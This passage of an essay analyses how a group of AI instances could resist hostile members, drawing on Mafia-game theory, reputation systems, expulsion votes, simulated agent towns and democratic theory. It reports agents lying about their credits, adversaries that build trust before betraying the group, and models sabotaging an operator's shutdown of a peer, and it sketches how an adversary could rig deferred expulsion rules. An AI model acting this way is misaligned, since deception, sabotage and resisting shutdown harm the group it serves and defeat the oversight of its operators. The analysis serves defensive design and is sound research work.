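An attacker who can choose the best-connected positions therefore needs only about a sixth as many agents as one who can't. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in a network than in a population where everyone can meet, so tests without a network may make a group look safer than it is. With Phi-4, for example, the median share of agents needed to overturn the weaker of two conventions was 26% when everyone could meet, but 10% when each agent had four contacts. Llama 3.1 was an exception, because its stronger conventions were harder to overturn in a network,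 with a median of 31% compared with 24% when everyone could meet.

All these models are now old, and the agents had no reason to care which name won. A convention that affects how well the software works might be much harder to overturn, because members would notice the consequences. Percentages from a population of 10,000 also don't apply directly to a group of ten. But the compute group may also have a best-connected member if one instance coordinates the work and talks to all the others, while they rarely talk to each other. An adversary in that position could spread its own meaning of "tested" through every task it assigns.

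The group could write its definitions in a shared document and require seven votes to change them. Three adversaries could then no longer change the official meaning by repetition, but the faithful members would have to check the document instead of copying the usage in the last message they received.

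## Can members identify an adversary and vote it out?

The defences described so far limit what the compute group's adversaries can do but don't remove them. Expelling them would be better if the faithful members can identify them and the adversaries can't rejoin under new names.

### An informed minority against an uninformed majority

The party game Mafia is a simple model of this problem. The mafia members know one another, while each citizen knows only its own role. In every round, all players vote to remove one player, whose role then becomes public. The mafia then secretly choose a citizen to remove. The citizens win if they vote out every mafia member, and otherwise the mafia win.

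Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that citizens can do no better than remove players at random. A better rule would have to rely on how players behave, and mafia members can behave exactly like citizens until they are a majority, after which they win whatever the citizens do.

The players can make a random choice without trusting anyone to make it for them. They all announce a whole number at the same moment, add the numbers up and divide by the number of players, and the remainder picks out who leaves. One faithful player choosing at random is enough to make the result random. But a player who heard the other numbers first could choose the victim. (The compute group could use the same method to draw lots for a ballot.)

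Let R be the number of players, and suppose the mafia has η√R members, where η is fixed. By the theorem, the mafia's chance of winning a large enough game lies between two bounds that depend only on η, both strictly between 0 and 1. The chance approaches 1 as η grows and 0 as η shrinks. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, the two sides had even odds when the mafia had about 0.643√R members. In a game of 10,000 players, that is about 64 mafia members, or less than 1% of the players.

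Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objects that the theorem doesn't support this square-root rule. The objection fails, because Yao's counterexample uses bounds that change with R, which the theorem doesn't allow. But Yao also gives a useful formula for small groups. If W(c, f) is the chance that f adversaries beat c faithful members, then

W(c, f) = c/(c + f) × W(c − 2, f) + f/(c + f) × W(c − 1, f − 1)

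The first term covers a vote that removes a faithful member, after which the adversaries remove another. The second covers a vote that removes an adversary. W is 1 once the adversaries outnumber the faithful members, and 0 once no adversaries are left. For a group of ten, the formula gives the middle column of this table:

| Adversaries among ten | Chance that they win | Chance without secret removals |
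|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 49% | 22% |
| 3 | 71% | 38% |
| 4 | 88% | 57% |

In the last column, the group removes members only by random vote, and the adversaries' chance is f/(c + 1). Much of their strength in the game therefore comes from the secret removals. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that the square root appears because the citizens act in only half the rounds. With three votes for every secret removal, the mafia would need on the order of R^(3/4) members. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 1,000 of 10,000 players, rather than 100. Yao offers a proof, though its bounds loosen as the group grows.

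Adversaries in the compute group may also be able to remove members secretly. An instance that can kill other instances' processes, as Anthropic's three rival instances did, can stop a faithful member from voting without anyone knowing who did it.

### What an investigator adds

Some versions of the game include a detective, a citizen who secretly learns one player's role in each round. Braverman and colleagues show that a single detective greatly improves the citizens' odds. In a game with a million players and no detective, a mafia of about 640 has an even chance of winning. With one detective, the citizens have a real chance against any mafia smaller than 1/49 of the players, or about 20,000 in a game of that size, and they become almost certain to win as the mafia's share shrinks.

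Knowing who the citizens are helps most. The detective is unlikely to survive long enough to find more than half of the mafia, and the rest could still win. So in the strategy that Braverman and colleagues analyse, the detective identifies citizens until the confirmed citizens outnumber the mafia, then privately sends each of them the list. The detective then asks the group to vote it out. Its role is revealed when it is removed, which proves that the list is genuine, and the listed citizens can then coordinate their votes as the mafia do.

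An operator who could read each instance's instructions and memory would play the detective's role in the compute group. By this reasoning, the operator might do more good by certifying a core of faithful members than by hunting for adversaries. But the strategy relies on the game revealing players' roles when they are eliminated. Expelling an instance from a real group doesn't reveal whether it was an adversary, so the group can't learn from its mistakes unless somebody examines the instance afterwards. Someone who falsely claimed to be the detective would also run little risk of exposure.

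### How many mistakes a group can afford

Expelling one faithful member by mistake can give the adversaries a permanent veto. The compute group has three adversaries among its ten members, which is just inside the one-third limit, and a threshold of seven votes works. Expelling a member at random has a 70% chance of removing a faithful one, which would leave six faithful members and three adversaries. A safe threshold would still be seven votes, so the faithful members could no longer reach it on their own.

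For each adversary the group expels, it can wrongly expel two faithful members and still stay within the limit. If it expels x adversaries and y faithful members, it stays within the limit when 10 − x − y is greater than 3(3 − x), which means that y can be at most 2x. The order also matters, because expelling even one faithful member before the first adversary would put the group over the limit.

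### Weighting votes by past performance

A group can also reduce a suspect's influence without expelling it. In a reputation system, members with better records get more weight. One of the simplest is Beta Reputation, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, use as a point of comparison for their own system. Each member has a positive score α and a negative score β, which both start at 1. After each task, the member receives a quality rating u between 0 and 1, and the system updates the scores:

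α → α + u

β → β + (1 − u)

A member's weight is proportional to α/(α + β). A newcomer starts at 0.5. After 20 perfect ratings it reaches 21/22, or about 0.95, and one bad answer lowers that only to 0.91. Twenty completely bad answers would bring the member back to a newcomer's weight.

A patient adversary can exploit this. Suppose the three adversaries in the compute group earn 20 perfect ratings each through careful work, while the seven faithful members are right 70% of the time. Each adversary then has a weight of about 0.95, and each faithful member about 0.68. The adversaries hold 30% of the seats but 37.5% of the voting weight, which is more than a third.

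In Johnson's design for reviewing contributions to a shared knowledge base, a member gains reputation when its vote matches the final decision and loses it when the vote doesn't. Instance 3 would therefore lose weight every time it stood alone against a mistaken majority. Johnson argues that honest members will still end up with higher reputations than malicious ones, but acknowledges that the argument is circular because it assumes honest members already hold most of the weight. The design also gives a bonus to a member whose formal challenge later overturns a decision, which would help instance 3 if the group ever discovered its mistake.

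### Attackers who build trust first

MiniRep tries to catch such adversaries by checking each answer before counting it. One small model estimates whether the answer is correct, and another looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the group already agrees. A suspicious answer loses weight immediately, regardless of its author's record. A member's weight falls faster after bad answers than it rises after good ones, but it can recover after several acceptable answers.

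The system also limits how much copies of one model can count. Three equally weighted copies have a combined weight 1.11 times that of one. The limit requires a reliable record of which model each agent runs on. It wouldn't help the compute group, because it would shrink all ten copies' weights together.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them hostile, on 100 tasks of each kind. The agents kept the same identities throughout, submitted every answer on time and did not debate. These are average scores across different mixes of models and seven kinds of attack:

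| Method | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, under attack | Programming, no attack | Programming, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59% | 44% | 80% | 52% |
| Beta Reputation | 55% | 54% | 77% | 74% |
| MiniRep | 67% | 62% | 78% | 78% |

In programming, having any reputation system provided most of the protection. MiniRep's advantage was clearest in mathematics. Its results were mixed on a third task, labelling emotions in text.

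In one attack, the hostile agents behaved well for 30 tasks and then attacked on all the remaining 70. With one mix of models, programming accuracy under equal votes fell from 83% to 45–48%, depending on which agents were hostile. Accuracy stayed at 81–82% under MiniRep and at 75–80% even under Beta Reputation. But 70 attacks in a row give a reputation system many chances to lower the attacker's standing. A more dangerous adversary would behave well for a year and then betray the group in a single important vote. MiniRep's check of the current answer might still catch that vote if the question had a right answer, but it would have little to check against when members vote on how to share out hours.

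MiniRep is also much better at limiting hostile agents' influence than at identifying them. In mathematics, its detector flagged about 35% of hostile answers and 9% of the others. In programming, it flagged about 10% of hostile answers and 5% of the others, so in a group of three hostile and seven faithful agents, slightly more than half of the flags would fall on faithful agents. Evidence this weak can justify temporarily reducing an agent's weight, but not expelling it.

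### Blacklisting the lowest scorers

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) goes further and excludes suspects. Each protected agent has a small model that scores every message the agent receives. After each round, the agent blacklists the k agents with the lowest scores and ignores them for the rest of the debate. The agents don't vote on whom to exclude. Each keeps its own blacklist, so a suspect can still talk to any agent that hasn't blocked it.

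In the threat model, adversaries have the same abilities as faithful agents and differ only in their aims. Defenders can read all the messages but can't inspect or reset another agent. In tests with five faithful agents and three adversaries, the system classified 86–92% of agents correctly, depending on the set of questions. It missed 9–14% of the adversaries and wrongly flagged 8–13% of the faithful agents, though the paper's abstract describes detection as close to 100%. Against the three most effective attacks, the group's accuracy recovered to 83–88% by the third round, compared with 97–98% without an attack.

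If these rates held in the compute group, expulsion would be worthwhile. On average, the group would lose fewer than one of its seven faithful members and more than two and a half of its three adversaries. That ratio is well below the limit of two wrongful expulsions for each correct one.

There are two reasons to doubt that the results would hold. Feng and Pan trained the scoring model to prefer accurate, constructive messages to misleading or incorrect ones, so it can't readily tell an honest mistake from sabotage. They also discussed adversaries that distort the debate gradually or imitate good answers, but didn't test either kind. An adversary that gave good answers until the decisive round would probably not score near the bottom before then.

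The rule also blacklists the k lowest-scoring agents in the first round, even if there are no adversaries. These may well include a member whose evidence nobody else has seen.

### Keeping ballots hidden

Reputation creates another weakness when members can see each other's votes. Some will copy whoever has the best record, so an adversary that has built up a good reputation controls more than its own vote. Johnson's design prevents this by keeping votes sealed.

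Members can seal their votes without a trusted ballot keeper by using a commit–reveal scheme. Each member first publishes a digital fingerprint of its vote combined with a secret random number. Once all the fingerprints are in, the members reveal their votes and numbers, and anyone can check that these match the fingerprints. Without the random number, others could compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one a member had published. A member can still refuse to reveal its vote after seeing the others' votes, so the group has to decide in advance how to count a missing vote.

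In the stress test of Johnson's simulation, only 25 of the 100 rule-based agents were honest. Another 20 were malicious, and 10 built up trust before exploiting it. The rest were lazy, broken, strategic or inclined to copy the member with the highest reputation. Five reviewers voted on each of 1,000 contributions. Precision, the share of accepted contributions that were actually good, was as follows:

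| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Full design | 0.807 |
| Majority vote | 0.740 |
| Full design without reputation | 0.738 |
| Full design without hidden votes | 0.721 |
| Accepting everything | 0.430 |

Reputation explains the advantage over majority voting, since the design without it did about as well as a plain majority. Hidden votes made an even larger difference. Without them, the reputation system did worse than no reputation system, presumably because imitators copied trusted members to gain trust they could then abuse.

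The design relies on a trusted program, the orchestrator, which carries out every decision but does not vote. It also includes penalties that rise from warnings to bans, and a quarantine for agents that seem broken rather than hostile. None of the runs triggered a penalty, so the simulation offers no evidence about how well the group would punish an adversary or how often it would punish the wrong member.

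Even if ballots are hidden during a vote, the group has to publish individual votes afterwards to update reputations, and adversaries can then see who voted against them. Keeping ballots secret permanently would protect voters from retaliation, but the group could not then use the votes to update reputations.

### Do groups of models expel anyone?

A group that has identified an adversary still has to pass a vote to remove it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied this in a simulated fishery called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and any agent that can't get seven units of fish in a round drops out. The agents write laws as short programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. In the harshest version, the lake eventually supports only four agents.

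The agents often drafted laws to exile members but almost never passed them. Of 2,171 proposals, 17% named someone to remove, but only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. In the harshest version, members voted for exile laws 6% of the time when they would be removed and only 18% of the time when they would be spared.

These groups had no adversary, and exile was meant to save fish, so the agents had good reason to hesitate. The result may not carry over to a member caught sabotaging the group. The proposals were also often drastic. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 exile laws that named victims were for removing at least two members at once.

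However, delaying removal may harm the group. In all seven runs where the first removal came in the first three rounds, the group lasted to the end without anyone starving. When the first removal came in the seventh round or later, this happened in only one of six runs. These numbers are small, and groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with. When agents were allowed to reason at length before acting, they proposed and passed more exile laws, and the share of groups that survived without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%.

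The vote depended heavily on whether the ballot showed that someone would be exiled. Before each vote, a program tried out the law on the current state of the lake and listed its immediate effects. If the law would exile someone only in a future shortage, the list did not mention it. Rehm tested two versions of one law that differed only in when the exile would happen. The version with immediate exile, where the list named the victim, won 8% of votes, while the version with future exile won 55%.

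Most voters noticed the hidden effect, but many of them voted for the law anyway. When the removal was deferred, 67% of voters who saw the usual one-sentence summary mentioned the effect in their reasons, as did 80% of those who saw the full program. Showing the program cut support for the deferred removal from 74% to 35%, but it reduced support for a harmless version of the law by a similar proportion. Telling voters which member the law would later remove worked somewhat better, cutting support from 55% to 33%.

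Concern for others explains little of this. Naming the future victim lowered a voter's support by 39 percentage points when the victim was that voter, but by less than 6 points when it was someone else.

Other experiments suggest that models do protect one another. Rehm cites *Peer-preservation in frontier models* (2026), in which Potter and colleagues found that models will sabotage an operator's attempt to shut down a peer. Their agents also demanded an appeal before the shutdown. If faithful instances do the same for a compromised copy, they could keep an adversary in the group even after the operator has identified it. They might also protect a faithful member from a false accusation. Rehm's results suggest that this tendency is weak when models are voting on a rule for future removals.

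### Turning expulsion against faithful members

An adversary in the compute group could use a deferred law to expel another member. It might propose that any instance whose job runs 20% over its estimate loses its vote. The rule sounds fair, and a preview on Monday would show no effect. If the adversary then breaks the tests that instance 3 relies on, instance 3's job runs over and the rule expels it. The group could guard against this by testing each law on several possible future states, including bad ones, and listing every member it would remove in any of them. It could also require a separate vote for each expulsion, so that no rule removes a member automatically.

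An adversary could also try to persuade faithful members to leave. In a separate test in the harshest conditions, Rehm asked agents to vote on their own removal. 91% of the votes were in favour when the instructions included a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% when the sentence was about self-interest. Both sentences came from the experimenter, and a message from another member might have less effect. But an appeal to duty should work best on members who care about the group, while an adversary can ignore it.

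Requiring proof of misconduct seems to offer some protection against unjustified removals. When Rehm told voters that a removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for removing a peer fell by 28 points, because the proposed law met none of those conditions. Telling them that the removed member would die lowered support by only 10 points. But these requirements also protect an adversary that has no violations or warnings until it has done its damage.

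False accusations can also wear a group down even when they fail. Johnson's design limits how many challenges a member can file in a given period and lowers a member's reputation when a challenge fails, although the simulation did not test these limits. Such penalties might discourage a faithful member who suspects an adversary but can't yet prove it from filing a challenge.

Because expulsion takes seven votes, three adversaries can't expel a faithful member unless four other faithful members join them, but a single doubter among the faithful members can save an adversary.

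The operator can replace an expelled instance with a fresh copy of the model, an option human groups lack. After a wrongful expulsion, the group then still has ten members, three of them adversaries, so the mistake no longer gives the adversaries a veto. Even replacing a member at random would have a 30% chance of removing an adversary. Replacement works only if the hostility came from the old instance's memory or instructions, and if the fresh copy doesn't read the same planted text. The group also loses whatever the old instance knew, which in instance 3's case includes the contents of the crash log. Members could save notes for their replacements, but a compromised member's notes might compromise its replacement too.

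## What has happened when AI agents were left to make and follow their own laws?

In Rehm's fishery, each law is a program that runs automatically, so agents can't vote for a catch limit and then ignore it. In most other simulated societies, agents can break the law, so a group can fail either because it passes no useful laws or because its members disobey the ones it has.

Early experiments covered only part of this question. In GovSim (2024), the simulation that Rehm extended, agents had to avoid overfishing a shared lake, but the task did not include writing laws. Project Sid (2024) put AI agents in the video game Minecraft, where some campaigned to change the tax law. That simulation lasted four hours, according to *Emergence World*, whose own simulated towns ran for fifteen days.

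### Five towns with the same constitution

The company Emergence AI set up five towns, each with ten agents in the same ten roles, such as scientist, resource strategist and conflict mediator. In four towns, a single model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

Agents constantly lose energy and die when it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which they earn from grants they vote to give one another. The software also lets them steal credits, punch each other and burn buildings, although their instructions describe these acts as criminal.

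Each town starts with a constitution of five articles. Any agent can propose a law, and it passes if 70% of the agents support it. The proposer counts as a yes vote, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more. A separate AI administrator carries out the decision, for instance by amending the constitution or removing an agent.

The table combines results from the paper and the company's web page on *Emergence World* with voting figures that Tyl (2026), in *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, took from the company's charts:

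| Town | Proposals | Votes cast | Share voting yes | New articles | Crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 332 | 98% | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26 | 161 | 73% | 12 | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 35 | 80% | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | none | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 59 | 178 | 63% | 15 | 352 | 3 |

Crimes are punches, thefts and arson attacks that succeeded. The share voting yes is the percentage of individual votes, not of proposals that passed, although Gizmodo reported that Gemini's voters had rejected 27% of their proposals. The paper puts the mixed town's share of yes votes closer to 55%.

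The agents in the GPT-5-mini town made two proposals but never voted on either, and all of them died within seven days because they neglected the actions they needed to survive. Gemini's agents made laws but also committed the most crimes. Grok's agents failed at both lawmaking and limiting crime, and all of them were dead in about four days.

Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a requirement that public claims be testable. They committed no crimes, and all of them survived.

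However, the crime totals show only whether agents obeyed the designers' prohibitions. The researchers did not measure whether agents followed the articles they had added themselves, so the results don't show whether anyone in the Claude town paid the tax on inactivity.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 messages, agents said they had no credits left and asked others for one, when the town's records showed they had some. The researchers confirmed 12 deceptive messages in the mixed town, five in the Gemini town and four in the Grok town. These counts exaggerate the number of separate lies, because one lie sent to five agents counts five times. The first suspicious message in the Claude town came on the tenth day, so a test that ended before then would have missed the problem.

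It is unclear whether these lies broke the law, because the paper lists deception among the acts the rules explicitly prohibit but elsewhere describes it as conduct that breaks no explicit rule.

The researchers ran each town several times and reported one representative run. They say the overall outcome was consistent across runs, but don't report how much the numbers varied. They work for the company that built the platform. They used cheaper models instead of each developer's best.

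The agents' instructions probably increased the number of crimes. Each agent has to maintain its "influence", and its instructions list punching and intimidating others as ways to do so, though they also classify physical violence as criminal. The conflict mediator has instructions to create conflict, including through physical confrontations. The Gemini agents' 683 crimes are therefore poor evidence of how they would behave in an ordinary workplace. The comparison between models is more informative, since Claude's agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes.

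### Is 98% agreement a good sign?

The company treats a yes share of 55–85% as healthy and calls the Claude town's voting a "rubber-stamp dynamic". But the company chose that range itself, and it doesn't match how the towns fared. By the company's figures, the Gemini, Grok and mixed towns all fell within the range but had hundreds of crimes, mass deaths or both.

The voting procedure may also hide some dissent. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides the proposer support it, so the other three may never vote. If three agents opposed every law but always reached the town hall last, the recorded votes would still be nearly unanimous. That is unlikely to happen every time, and if opponents vote as promptly as supporters, the 98% figure is about right.

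The agents were instructed to weigh the pros and cons of each proposal and not to vote for everything, and the constitution called for independent judgment. However, an agent regains influence when its proposal is accepted, which gives agents a reason to support one another's proposals. Every town had the same incentive, so it can't explain why Claude's agents agreed so much more than the others.

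A simpler explanation is that ten copies of one model tend to like the same proposals. Their agreement would then be sincere, but it would be weak evidence that the laws were good. But Gemini's and Grok's agents were also copies and disagreed more often, so Claude's agents may be more agreeable as well as more alike.

Whether agents would reject a bad law matters more than how often they approve proposals. The researchers could have tested this by submitting a few harmful proposals in reasonable language. If Claude's agents had approved those as readily as the rest, a single adversary could have passed almost anything despite the 70% threshold. If the agents had rejected the harmful proposals, the 98% approval rate would suggest that most of their own proposals were sensible.

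Vote trading seems to have been rare. In the Grok town, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the researchers found no completed bribes and could confirm only two completed vote purchases. One was an exchange of votes with no payment, and in the other the recipient returned the money.

### The same models among different neighbours

The mixed town shows how the four models behaved when most of their neighbours ran on something else. The paper gives the share of each model's actions that were violations:

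| Model | In a town of its own copies | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The company emphasises on its web page that Claude's agents, peaceful among themselves, began to intimidate and steal in the mixed town. The claim rests on three acts by one agent, Kade, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. Flora, a Gemini agent, had twice burned both Kade's home and the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. That looks more like retaliation than like gradually adopting the other agents' habits. Still, it shows that agents that behave well among copies of themselves may not behave well elsewhere.

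Grok's improvement was much larger. *Emergence World* suggests that living among more law-abiding agents restrained the Grok agents, but their roles may also have mattered. In the Grok town, the first fight was between the intelligence specialist and the conflict mediator, whose role encouraged confrontation. In the mixed town, Gemini ran the mediator, and Grok ran only the intelligence specialist, the scientist and the engineer. A fairer test would compare only those three roles across the two towns.

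Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents in the mixed town. The company's total is 352 crimes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's arson attacks, 28 in one place and 56 in another. Crime levelled off around the time seven agents died, so the town may have become calmer only because fewer agents were left.

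Nobody had instructed Flora or Mira to make the town fail, but together they resemble two adversaries in a group of ten. The seven-vote threshold can withstand two hostile voters, but it didn't protect the town because these agents did their damage by burning buildings, which requires no votes. The town kept passing laws, but agents could still use the arson tool.

The agents eventually voted to remove Mira. According to the company, Mira itself cast the decisive vote. A procedure that needs the offender's vote would not work against an adversary that wants to stay. Tyl places this episode in the Gemini town, but all ten agents there survived, so it more likely happened in the mixed town.

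A law can also fail after it passes, as one did in the mixed town. The surviving agents approved a proposal to create a new agent and wrote in a welcome letter that its arrival would raise their "Byzantine fault tolerance" from three members to four, the minimum for withstanding one adversary without signed messages. The town hall recorded the proposal as carried out, but the new agent never appeared.

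The researchers did not plant an adversary in any of the five towns. According to the paper, the platform can simulate an agent that goes rogue or impersonates others, but the researchers did not use that feature in this study. Ruan and Zhang note the same gap in De CivAI (2025), an earlier system in which agents propose policies, deliberate and vote. An obvious next experiment would be to replace one of Claude's ten agents with an adversary and see whether the other nine still approve nearly everything.

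### A charter from outside

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) kept the model the same and changed the institutions, the reverse of what *Emergence World* did. Its society had 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators from different parties and a prime minister. It went through ten legislative sessions, with a budget crisis in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth. The agents had traumatic life stories and hidden agendas, which gave some of them reasons to act selfishly.

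The researchers compared a minimal charter, whose few rules were weakly enforced, with a more demanding one. Under the second, legislators and the prime minister were told to include minorities, state the trade-offs in their decisions and put public welfare first. In some runs, an AI mediator also summarised the arguments and drafted compromises.

To measure self-serving behaviour, a program searched speeches, bills and news reports for telltale language, such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate. It weighted each instance by severity and combined them into an index:

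| Institutions | Self-serving behaviour | Policies enacted | Citizen welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 | −0.21 |
| Demanding charter, free debate | 0.92 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Demanding charter, mediator | 0.45 | 9 | 0.18 |

The demanding charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again. But the index measures what agents say, and an agent told to put public welfare first may just describe the same power grab in more public-spirited terms. Welfare also improved, which suggests that more than the language changed, although each version had only a few runs.

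The study also provides little evidence about self-made laws, because the designers wrote the charter and put it into the agents' instructions. The agents neither proposed it nor voted for it. The result is still useful to an operator, who could give the compute group a similar charter before its first vote. Adding a mediator is riskier, because the mediator writes the compromise that everyone else votes on, and an adversary in that role could shape every decision.

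### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents vote for with rules that a computer search finds for them. Groups of six agents, all running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, played three kinds of games. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent doing worst.

In some groups, the agents wrote their own rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, which the agents decided on by simple majority vote, without debate. Other groups received fixed rules from an evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules, tested the versions in simulated games and kept the ones that scored best. A third set of groups had no rules beyond those of the game.

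In one of the games, every agent receives ten tokens each round and decides how many to contribute to a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the agents. If all six agents contribute everything, each gets 15 tokens. If one keeps its ten while the others contribute theirs, it ends up with 22.5 and the others with 12.5. Each agent therefore earns more by holding back, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

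The researchers scored each group on productivity and survival, minus a penalty for conflict. They also tried the pool game with lower multipliers, keeping the rules that the search had found for 1.5:

| Pool multiplier | No added rules | Rules from a vote | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the productivity standard changes with the multiplier. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

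At the original multiplier, the search produced much better rules than the vote. It also scored higher in a resource-gathering game, 0.46 to 0.32. The three approaches did about equally well in a trading game. But the search had an advantage, because it selected its rules using the same score the researchers used to compare the groups.

When the multiplier fell to 0.75, the rules from the search became the worst of the three. They still required every agent to contribute all ten tokens, although each would now get back only 7.5. The agents who wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and did better than groups without added rules in all three versions. Self-government may therefore be most useful when conditions change and nobody outside the group updates its rules.

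Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the search's success to punishment. One of its rules told agents to spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed fewer than ten. But the agents who wrote their own rules never proposed paying to punish one another in 30 runs across the three games. The researchers conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The paper's appendix defines conflict in the pool game as the tokens that agents spend on punishment, and reports a conflict score of zero in every run. So agents following the rules the search found seem to have punished one another rarely, if ever. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make them contribute, or they may have contributed mainly because the rules told them to put in ten tokens.

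The self-governing groups were also willing to penalise their members. In 29 of the 30 runs, they adopted penalties that they expected the system to impose. One group required a minimum contribution and stated that any shortfall would be deducted automatically. But no part of the simulation carried out these deductions, so the agents just read the rule and decided whether to obey it.

These groups therefore passed laws but had no way to impose the penalties. Rehm's fishing agents did not have this problem. When fish were plentiful, letting agents govern themselves raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. Under the harshest scarcity, this advantage disappeared.

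## Can self-interest and outside enforcement replace good will?

Suppose no instance in the compute group cares about the software project. Each only wants hours for its own work and will ignore Monday's vote whenever it benefits from doing so. Immanuel Kant thought even a group like this could live under laws. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, he wrote that the problem of organising a state has a solution "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". His devils all need general laws to survive, but each secretly wants to be exempt. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against one another, so that they behave in public as if they had none.

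Kant's solution works only if the devils want to survive and are clever enough to see what that requires. A self-interested instance fits this description, but an adversary may not. The devils also submit to coercive laws, so someone or something has to enforce them.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) points out that no third party can make a country's ruler hold elections. Democracy therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that everyone who could overturn it prefers not to.

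### When a losing member complies

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Adam Przeworski argues that people might accept even a ruler chosen by coin toss. The losers might gain more today by rebelling, but if they wait, they may win a later toss. Fearon turns this idea into a small repeated game, which needs only slight changes to fit the compute group.

Suppose the group has split into two camps, and each Monday's vote gives all 1,000 hours to the winning camp. The losers can accept the result or try to seize the scheduler. Four numbers determine which is better for them:

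- p is their chance of winning any later vote.
- q is their chance of winning a fight, after which they would control the hours for good.
- α is the share of the hours that a fight would destroy, in that week and every later one.
- δ is how much they value next week's hours compared with this week's.

If the losers accept, they get nothing this week and expect 1,000p hours in each later week, which is worth 1,000 × δp/(1 − δ) to them now. If they fight, they can expect 1,000 × (1 − α)q/(1 − δ). They comply when

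p ≥ (1 − α)q/δ

(Fearon's condition has no δ, because he compares the two choices before a vote and not after a defeat.) If a fight is an even bet that would destroy 40% of the hours, and δ is 0.9, accepting is worth 9,000p hours and fighting is worth 3,000. The losers comply if they have at least a one-in-three chance of winning later votes. Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

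| Situation | Chance of winning later votes that the losers need |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 33% |
| A fight would destroy 80% of the hours | 11% |
| The losers have the scheduler's password, so q is 90% | 60% |
| The losers expect to shut down soon, so δ is 0.25 | More than 100%, so they always fight |

Przeworski describes voting as "flexing muscles". If everybody is equally strong, the count shows who would win a fight, and the losers can see that rebellion would probably fail. He adds that this stops working once force depends on technology and training instead of numbers. In the compute group, instance 9 has the passwords to the machines and might beat the other nine together, so it would learn very little about its chances in a fight from losing a vote nine to one.

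The problem in the last row is specific to AI instances. An instance that will shut down after its subtask gains nothing from the prospect of a better outcome next month unless it cares about the copies that come after it.

A camp that never wins has no reason to wait either. Przeworski reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They are also much more durable in rich countries, which *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski, 2005) attributes to how much people there would lose by turning against democracy. The compute group could also guarantee the losing camp a share that it would risk by turning against the system. If that camp always received 200 of the 1,000 hours, it would need about a 19% chance of winning later, instead of 33%, to have a reason to wait.

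Now suppose the losers are adversaries who want to waste as many hours as possible. Accepting the result wastes nothing, while a fight wastes 400 hours a week whoever wins it. They will therefore fight whatever their chances in later votes, even if they are guaranteed a share. Making a fight more destructive can backfire. If it would destroy 80% of the hours, self-interested losers comply more readily, but adversaries can do twice as much damage.

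Penalties that remove an adversary's means of doing harm can still be useful. Taking away instance 9's passwords would protect the group even if the threat of losing them did not deter instance 9.

### Acting together against a cheat

Fearon thinks this account of democracy doesn't explain why elections are held. A coin toss would share power over time just as well, and two camps that disliked risk would do better to agree on a fixed split. He argues that elections help people act together when they can't see everything the ruler does.

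In his model, a ruler divides up resources, and citizens can remove the ruler if enough of them protest. Protesters give something up, and a small protest achieves nothing. If citizens see only their own shares and cannot see small protests, the ruler ends up keeping everything, because nobody can tell whether others also have a reason to protest. Regular elections provide a public signal. If the ruler cancels one, everyone notices at once and knows that the others have noticed.

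*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) also treats the defence of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. In Weingast's game, as Fearon describes it, two groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either. The ruler then has a selfish reason to respect the rights of both.

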